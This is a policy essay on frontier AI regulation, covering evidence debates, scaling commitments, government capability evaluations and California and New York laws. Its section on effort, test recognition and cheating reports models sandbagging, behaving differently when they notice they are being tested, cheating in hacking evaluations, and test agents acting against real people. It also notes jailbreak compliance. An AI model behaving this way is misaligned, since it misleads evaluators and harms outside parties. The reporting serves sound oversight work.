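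A fuller argument comes from two papers by Dean Ball, who favours light regulation and joined the White House science office in 2025. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposed a central AI regulator. With the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, he also opposed rules that apply to models above some technical threshold (Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Together the papers supply three premises:

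1. Legislators who don't yet understand a technology tend to regulate the wrong feature of it.
2. Early rules are hard to reverse, and interest groups soon learn to use them.
3. Government has few AI experts, and a badly aimed rule wastes their time.

If all three hold, a government should learn more before it commits itself to firm rules.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason step by step. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to have covered it.

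Ball's main example for the second premise is the US export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022 with a narrow range of products and grew within about two years into a framework covering data centres, chips and advanced models worldwide. This shows that rules can spread, but officials who keep rewriting a rule can also correct their early mistakes. The EU's compute threshold is a better example of an early choice that lasts, because the Commission has kept the original figure despite advice to raise it. Ball also expects industries that AI threatens, such as law, healthcare and education, to lobby a central regulator to slow the technology down.

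The third premise can support either side of the dispute. Ball points out that the agency enforcing the export controls has never had enough money for the job, even though both parties support the controls. If Congress underfunds an agency that enforces a popular law, it may also underfund one that only takes measurements. Britain did fund AISI without giving it a law to enforce, so capacity can come first. But a legislature that promises to regulate once the capacity exists may never have to keep the promise. Ball doesn't propose waiting for government to catch up, and would give most of the work to private bodies.

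Those who demand evidence before rules also need to say when there is enough of it. The seventeen researchers set four milestones: a classification of risks, research on marginal risk, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues found these too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. In their view, a public database of AI risks had arguably met the first before the article came out.

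### Waiting as a decision

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence understates the risks, that companies won't correct this voluntarily, and that the law can force them to. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Data is even scarcer for harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and its good record helped engineers neglect the warnings.

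Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing dangers down. Lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a possible defect can be used against the company in court, and Ford lost Grimshaw v. Ford after its staff had discussed risks internally. A duty to document risks would remove the advantage companies gain by not recording them.

Casper and colleagues therefore treat ignorance as a reason to adopt process rules, which govern how developers go about their work, but not substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule. A process rule, such as a duty to register large models with the government, produces the missing information, and if the size threshold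 is wrong, some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

They listed 15 goals of this kind, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of them. Britain and the United States had each met only one, by setting up a government institute to measure AI. Neither country had any of the listed duties that would have supplied its institute with information.

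The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". The 2025 edition, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, says that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities suddenly leap. This framing supports neither side of the dispute. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that the dilemma rules out both waiting for proof of every risk and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation. He wants public bodies to monitor capabilities continuously, decide in advance what findings would tighten the rules, and review their arrangements every three or six months.

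Casper and colleagues rely heavily on the history of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that calls for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but the warnings turned out to be right in all of them, so they can't show how often early warnings are wrong. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the researchers' article did not list. This is a good reason to check the article's argument, but it doesn't refute it.

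One objection is that process rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information gathered under the process rules persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This addresses people who fear the information itself, but it is a weaker response to Ball, who fears that lobbies will capture whatever office collects it.

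The strong form of the precondition claim, that rules should wait until the capacity exists, fails for process rules, because developers can fill in a register before any official can test a model. But process rules also create work for government, since someone eventually has to notice when an entry is misleading. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds partly by arguing that agencies can't yet evaluate risks well enough to use anything better.

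### California's middle course

In the California report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They recommended that developers publish information about their systems and safety practices and that outsiders check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". They also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and a system for reporting harm after release. Stricter requirements could follow as evidence accumulated.

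Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a broader idea of evidence that includes simulations and historical comparisons. For example, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They also drew the opposite conclusion from the point about lasting early choices, arguing that safety should be built in at the start because the internet's first designers made technical decisions that persisted after the risks became clear.

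The California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in draft in March 2025, and the evidence changed before the final version was published. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic said it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both warnings came from the companies' own safety reports, which no American law required them to publish.

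Transparency has support well beyond those who want strict regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some meaningful disclosure duties are "prudent and warranted", and California put much of the advice into law with SB 53. The promise of firmer duties later is the weak point, because Bommasani and colleagues did not specify what finding should trigger them. A future legislature would have to debate that again.

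### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky described a way to settle that argument in advance, which he had helped develop in 2023. A developer or regulator decides that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and delays the model if the protections aren't ready. People who expect the capability next year can agree on the same rule as people who never expect it, because the sceptics think the rule will require little more than testing.

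In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model could release it only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting that advice. The developer would also have to store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it could do neither, it should not even keep the model.

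Much then depends on the test. In the most convincing test, people without expertise would try to build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that test safely. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat to find out where novices most need help. Most developers use cheaper tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these would probably give poor advice, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a novice through the whole process. Karnofsky suggests a safety margin, with protections applied once tests show that the capability may be near.

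Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all adopted policies along these lines by 2024, and Anthropic's has since shown how they can fail. Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its policy on 24 February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company dropped several commitments, including one not to proceed where that would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic justified the changes by saying that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Anthropic also said the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

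Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalls that the original aim was to make companies work urgently on protections, which did not require ironclad commitments. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or found a way around them.

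Anthropic's reasons are a good argument for putting such commitments into law and having outsiders do the testing. A law that bound every developer in a country would remove the competition problem, at least domestically. Outside testers could report a dangerous result without delaying a product of their own. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned in 2025 that a legal trigger based on dangerous capabilities would discourage developers from looking for them. The precondition claim is strongest for this kind of rule, because without independent testers the law would most burden the companies that examined their models most carefully.

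### Rules that need less measurement

Other proposals try to avoid the problem by basing regulation on something easier to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative statute would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers.

An accountant can check such a figure more easily than an official can check training compute. Regulators who count compute must decide, for example, whether to include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted. Company-based rules can also cover dangers that no model test would find, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret algorithm. A covered company would report regularly on new capabilities in all its systems, including those it uses only internally, so its duty to report would not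 depend on what counts as a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but say that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one. They have no good answer if small companies can build dangerous models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that rules aimed at companies work poorly for models whose weights are public, may favour established firms, and can become box-ticking. Officials also can't tell from spending whether AI has become more dangerous. They could identify the covered companies without testing any models, but they would need to understand the models to judge the companies' reports or decide when to tighten the duties.

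#### Liability

Under tort law, people who suffer harm can sue whoever wrongfully caused it. In principle this can work without government measurement, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has its own reasons to look for dangers. American tort law probably already applies to AI developers for some harms.

Ball accepts liability for a developer's own accidents, such as a model that escapes a test and defrauds people. He opposes it for harm that customers cause by misusing a model, since victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. His practical objections are stronger than this analogy. Most tort cases are dismissed or settled, so few produce public findings of fact. Roughly half the compensation reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Judges and juries without expertise in AI would also write the first safety standards.

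Liability also works slowly for a technology that changes every few months, because a court acts only after someone has suffered harm. To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, the court needs to know what careful developers do. The proposal by Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, but only if companies were first required to produce those documents.

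#### Licensed private auditors

Under Ball's own proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met the standards would be immune from tort claims over misuse by customers, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, the commission could revoke a negligent auditor's licence, and all its clients would then lose their immunity.

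Ball argues that private bodies would adopt new technology faster than government, raise money more easily and win more trust from companies with secrets to protect. But the commission would still have to identify bad auditors, preferably before their failures led to a disaster. It might also hesitate to impose a penalty that would affect all of an auditor's clients, including careful ones.

By the summer of 2026, a related idea, an AI equivalent of FINRA, had powerful supporters. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google and the head of Google DeepMind called for an AI equivalent, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for one. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors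 under a voluntary accord with the White House.

Thomas wants industry to fund the new body through a levy on companies that provide computing power. The body could then offer engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would be unlikely to allow for civil servants. The membership threshold would start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A government supervisor built from CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, would update that threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas gives this task to the supervisor because the industry body's members would benefit from setting the threshold in their own favour. The supervisor would also continue to test frontier models before release.

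An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that such arrangements tend to come under more government control over time. Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934, but gave the SEC much more control over their rules in 1975 after self-regulation had fallen short. The Constitution also limits Congress's ability to give coercive powers to a private body. The essay argues instead for several specialised evaluators, each answering to an agency with expertise in its field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. CAISI would define the capability thresholds and set a minimum standard for every evaluator.

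Private auditors would thus do much of the routine work, but both Thomas and the Cato Institute leave the threshold, the judgement on which a trend-tracking rule depends, with the government's own testing centre. Supervising auditors might take fewer people than testing every model, but those people would need enough skill to tell when a private test was too easy.

### Losing the option to restrain AI

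Most of these proposals assume that a government can tighten its rules later if the evidence gets worse. In August 2026 Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, challenged that assumption in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). He lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One is the release of a dangerous model's weights. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it, so a government that acted after the release would have far more computers to control.

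Barnett therefore wants governments to track capabilities before such a model exists, paying particular attention to the automation of AI research. Developers would have to report serious incidents, their chip stocks and their models' capabilities. Governments could also use outside audits, staff interviews, or inspectors based permanently at the companies, as at nuclear power plants.

But he doubts that this tracking would show when to act. Benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and their scores are hard to translate into levels of risk, let alone firm limits. He also finds no clear points of no return, and warns that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He proposes acting early on things that are easier to observe, by locating existing chips, keeping chip production among a few producers and developing ways to check what the chips are doing.

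Someone who wants to measure first could object that this reasoning would justify action at any time, since the chance to act might always be about to disappear. Barnett partly answers this by asking only for steps that preserve the choice, at what he considers a small cost. But some of those steps go well beyond paperwork, such as location trackers that owners can't switch off and limits on direct sales of AI chips to small buyers. Ball had already warned that chips able to inspect their users' computations would have a security weakness by design, and that further controls would encourage rival countries to build their own chips.

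A government can count chips without an agreed measure of capability, so it could start that part of Barnett's plan immediately. It would still need people who could evaluate the models to help it decide whether to use the powers it had preserved.

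## What government evaluators measured, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2025, the British government had staff who could evaluate frontier models and two years of their results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December, drew on tests of more than 30 models. It plotted models from different years on the same charts, although a year earlier AISI had warned readers against tracking progress by comparing its separate test reports. AISI said the charts were not a forecast.

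### AISI's first trend lines

AISI sorts its hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. The best models completed apprentice tasks, which call for one to three years in the profession, less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about half the time two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

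UK AISI wrote more than 280 private, open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, models overtook them in biology in the first quarter of 2024 and in chemistry in the third. By 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', which works out to roughly 61%. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the best models scored nearly 90% higher than experts.

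A human baseline is useful for tracking a trend because it stays fixed, while last year's best model soon stops being an interesting comparison. It is less useful for judging danger. For example, models that could find the DNA sequences needed for a piece of genetic engineering still failed to assemble them in the right order.

The charts use step lines, which rise only when a new model beats the previous record, so a run of weak releases appears as a flat stretch. A lucky score stays on the line until a later model beats it. AISI reduced the role of luck by running most tasks ten times per model. It plotted each model at its original release date, even where it had tested a later version, so some older scores are probably too high for their dates. That would make progress look slower than it was.

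For the error bars, UK AISI calculated each model's success rate on every task and then applied the usual formula for the standard error of a mean:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and n is the number of tasks. If a model always solves eight of 16 tasks and always fails the other eight, its average is 50%, s is about 0.5, and the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Running the same tasks again would not reduce the standard error, because the uncertainty comes from which 16 tasks the testers happened to write.

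Whether that uncertainty matters depends on how a law defines its threshold. NIST has published statistical guidance for evaluators, illustrated with results from 22 frontier models. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. If the threshold applied only to the 16 tasks tested, the model's score would be exactly 50%, but developers would have a short list to prepare for. If it applied to hacking ability in general, the score could easily be off by 13 percentage points.

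Outsiders can't check the trend lines, because AISI does not name the models on its charts and keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. The secrecy makes sense for security, but a developer facing a legal duty would want to know at least its own score.

### The revised doubling time

In the trends report, AISI used METR's method to estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. It called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter.

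In February 2026, UK AISI internally revised its estimate down to 4.7 months. By the time it published that estimate in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had tested two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both were well above both the earlier trend and the revised one. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

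The later estimate uses the stricter standard of 80% success. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It let each model use at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and then fitted an exponential curve to the leading models:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the time since then in months and d is the doubling time. The 4.7-month estimate counts only from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, while the chart behind the eight-month figure starts in 2023. Some of the revision may therefore come from the choice of starting date. But AISI's November estimate had been eight months at 80% success as well, so the change of standard does not explain it.

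The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. UK AISI calculated a figure of 4.2 months for the same period from METR's software tasks. The agreement is more convincing because the two organisations used different tasks, but any flaw in METR's method would affect both estimates.

AISI's tests could not show the limits of the newest models, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

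Consider a ministry that wrote the eight-month figure into a rule in December 2025. The rule imposes duties once models complete eight-hour hacking tasks four times in five, and the ministry wants to know how long it has to prepare. It starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, which AISI put at 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. At eight months each, the ministry has until early 2029. At 4.7 months it has until the late summer of 2027. In fact Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of AISI's eight-hour tasks by April 2026. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so the ministry's starting point was a little low, but nowhere near enough to explain the difference.)

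The error would not have affected the trigger itself, which depends on what models can do and not on when anyone expected them to do it. But everything the ministry had scheduled around the trigger, such as hiring testers or writing the detailed requirements, would have been late. A threshold that rose automatically with the expected trend would have done worse. It would have risen eightfold in two years, while a 4.7-month doubling time implies a 34-fold rise in what models can do, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have ended up covering many ordinary ones.

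A rule could refer to AISI's latest published estimate instead of a fixed number. That would have kept the figure more current, though still three months behind what AISI knew, because AISI published its February estimate in May. But a drafter who took "upper bound" seriously would have planned for a faster pace from the start.

#### Simulated networks

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where they must carry out a long attack in stages without help. In the exercise described in AISI's trends report, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the exercises AISI was then using, including one that no model had finished before. GPT-5.5 also completed the other one. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that the models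 could break into a well-protected company.

The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI had tested before release, though both had the same name. Evaluators following a law that required one test per release would have recorded only the weaker result.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

The models at the top of AISI's hacking charts have always been closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so regulators need to know how long open-weight models take to gain the abilities of closed ones.

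UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for two open models from 2026, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. To keep the comparison with older results fair, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks and the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

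AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their real lag could be somewhat shorter. Cost was not a major obstacle to using the open models. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

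If the pattern continued, a government would have about half a year between a closed model becoming dangerous and a similar model becoming available to download. UK AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US centre, then called CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks. Kimi K3 came out only three months after the two closed models, so its failure to match them is consistent with a lag of four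 to seven months.

### The US centre's tests of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate the leading Chinese models. NIST published the first large result, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

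Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". His framing does not make the measurements wrong, and a gap of 94% to 8% is hard to produce by clever presentation. But the evaluation ranked two countries' models at one moment, so it was of little use for measuring the pace of progress.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was much closer to a trend measurement. It combined nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties with much the same formula as Epoch's index. Educational testers also use this formula to compare pupils who sat different exams. But CAISI applied it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, and gave every question the same slope. It then converted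 the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task where DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI plotted 35 models this way, using 16 benchmarks, and found that the best Chinese models were usually about eight months behind the best American ones.

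DeepSeek's own figures gave a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
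| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

*Selected results from CAISI's evaluation. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a part of the benchmark.*

All three models score so close to full marks on the science and mathematics questions that these tests barely separate them. The gap widens on the harder tests, including the two non-public tests that CAISI held or obtained. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up.

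CAISI still had to decide how to combine the results. Each field counts for a fifth of the total, so the one hacking benchmark weighs as much as three mathematics contests together. Different weights would have given a different lag, and so do different tests, as the estimates for this one model make plain:

| Measurement | How far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | about 2 months |
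| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields combined | about 8 months |

A rule that relaxed export controls or safety duties once rivals came within six months of the frontier would therefore have taken effect under one government's tests but not the other's. Both governments tested competently but asked different questions, so a statute would need to specify which question applies.

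### Keeping the questions secret

DeepSeek's weaker results on the private tests may mean that public test questions had leaked into its model's training data, or that DeepSeek had published only the benchmarks on which its model did well.

Secret questions are the obvious remedy, and NIST has begun to offer tests that use them. In July it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026), in which outside experts give NIST data that nobody else can see, and developers submit models to be tested on it. Both groups take part voluntarily. In the first three tasks, which are run by a NIST division separate from the AI centre, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks measures a dangerous ability yet, although the same arrangement could be used to do so.

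The centre, by then renamed CAISSI, worked on secret tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. In October 2026 they released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as how to synthesise a substance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models that recognised a question as open to misuse usually answered it anyway.

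Models' scores on DualChem leave room for improvement, unlike scores on many older tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later. Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the work in other fields, though Scale sells testing and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

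### How far a model helps its user

Good answers to chemistry questions don't prove that a model can guide a novice, so researchers also run uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. In July 2026, the government institutes' international network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published guidance that lists uplift studies among several kinds of evaluation. The studies it describes compare the model's users with a "status quo" such as internet access (NAAIMES, 2026).

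UK AISI asked people with no scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable procedure were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, this would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group. UK AISI also reported that novices could succeed at difficult hands-on laboratory work with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed.

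Uplift studies produce trend data slowly because each one needs new volunteers, since people who have done the task once are no longer novices. The comparison group also changes over time. Search engines now include AI answers, so an "internet only" group in 2027 may have more help than one in 2024. A shrinking difference between the groups could then mean that the internet had improved, not that models had become less dangerous.

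On 24 November 2026, CAISSI opened a draft on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February 2027. (SI is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre's earlier guidance on ordinary benchmarks, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Comments on that document were due by the end of March 2026.

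### Effort, test recognition and cheating

In one elicitation experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave a leading model, and the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version reached 25% success with about 13% as many tokens as a version AISI had not optimised. AISI cannot do this for every model and often lacks the access needed to train a model further for a task, so it expects its results to understate what models can do.

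This understatement probably changes over time, which distorts the trend more than a constant understatement would. UK AISI found that recent models gain the most from a larger token budget, so its fixed limit understates their abilities more than those of earlier models. Later work listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* showed that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. Letting the budget grow over time would overstate progress, because some of the gain would come from the extra tokens. A regulator would do better to measure each model twice, once under fixed conditions to follow the trend and once with as much effort as possible to find out what the model can do. AISI already does something like this, since it allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks.

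UK AISI also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models were failing on purpose. The monitor found no model that wrote down an intention to fail, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that the search could have missed a model that kept its intention out of its written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

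It is difficult to hide from a model that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI ran an AI agent inside a closed-off part of its research platform and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it. If each generation of models gets better at recognizing tests, scores could diverge from real ability even when the questions stay the same, and on a trend line this would look like a change in the rate of progress.

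Cheating inflates scores. In July 2026 UK AISI found that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so its staff have to read the transcripts, or have other models read them, before they can trust a pass. Running the tests has also become more hazardous. By the end of September AISI had disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it announced tighter security for its test systems and said more work remained.

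## Scheduled reviews and moving limits, 2025 to 2026

Within about three months, AISI revised its estimate of how fast AI hacking ability was growing. A threshold written into a statute usually has to last much longer. California and New York require a yearly report on whether their frontier AI laws need updating. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability that would loosen as safety methods improved.

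### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law mainly requires disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

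Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. By default, every three months they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. Developers do not have to let the state test their models. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

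By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell, before training or releasing a model, that the law will apply to them
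- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

None of the five items is about how dangerous a model is. The department must also consider technological developments and the scientific literature, so it could look at test results. But a developer can't know before training a model what it will be able to do, which makes a capability threshold hard to reconcile with the third item. The last item favours revenue over compute, because outsiders can rarely check a developer's compute figure.

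The statute settles which way the compute threshold should move, a question that divided experts on the EU's threshold. Under the statute, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so the number should rise as the frontier advances. The law would then no longer cover older models. The legislature acknowledged this gap, warning in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

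The department has no power under SB 53 to demand data from developers. Their release reports don't have to state training compute, so officials reviewing a compute threshold may have to estimate the figures themselves. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to other state agencies but has no similar provision for the summaries of internal risks. So the department may have to review the definition of a frontier model without seeing the state's best evidence about unreleased models.

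Only the legislature can change the definitions. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the department's role as offering guidance. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold itself, with a board's approval.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier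 AI Models* (2026).

The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, uses California's two thresholds and copies most of its disclosure duties. It is stricter in places, since developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. From 1 January 2028, the office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders and include "recommended updates to this article, if any". The act doesn't single out the thresholds for review or list what evidence the office should consider.

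New York's office is much better placed than California's department to collect evidence. It can make rules that require developers to report more, so it could presumably ask for training compute or test results. Large developers must also pay its running costs, in shares that the department sets. Because the payment is compulsory, it should give developers less influence than OpenAI had when it chose to fund FrontierMath. The thresholds are in the statute, though, so the office can change what developers report but not which developers the law covers.

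### Federal pressure on the two laws

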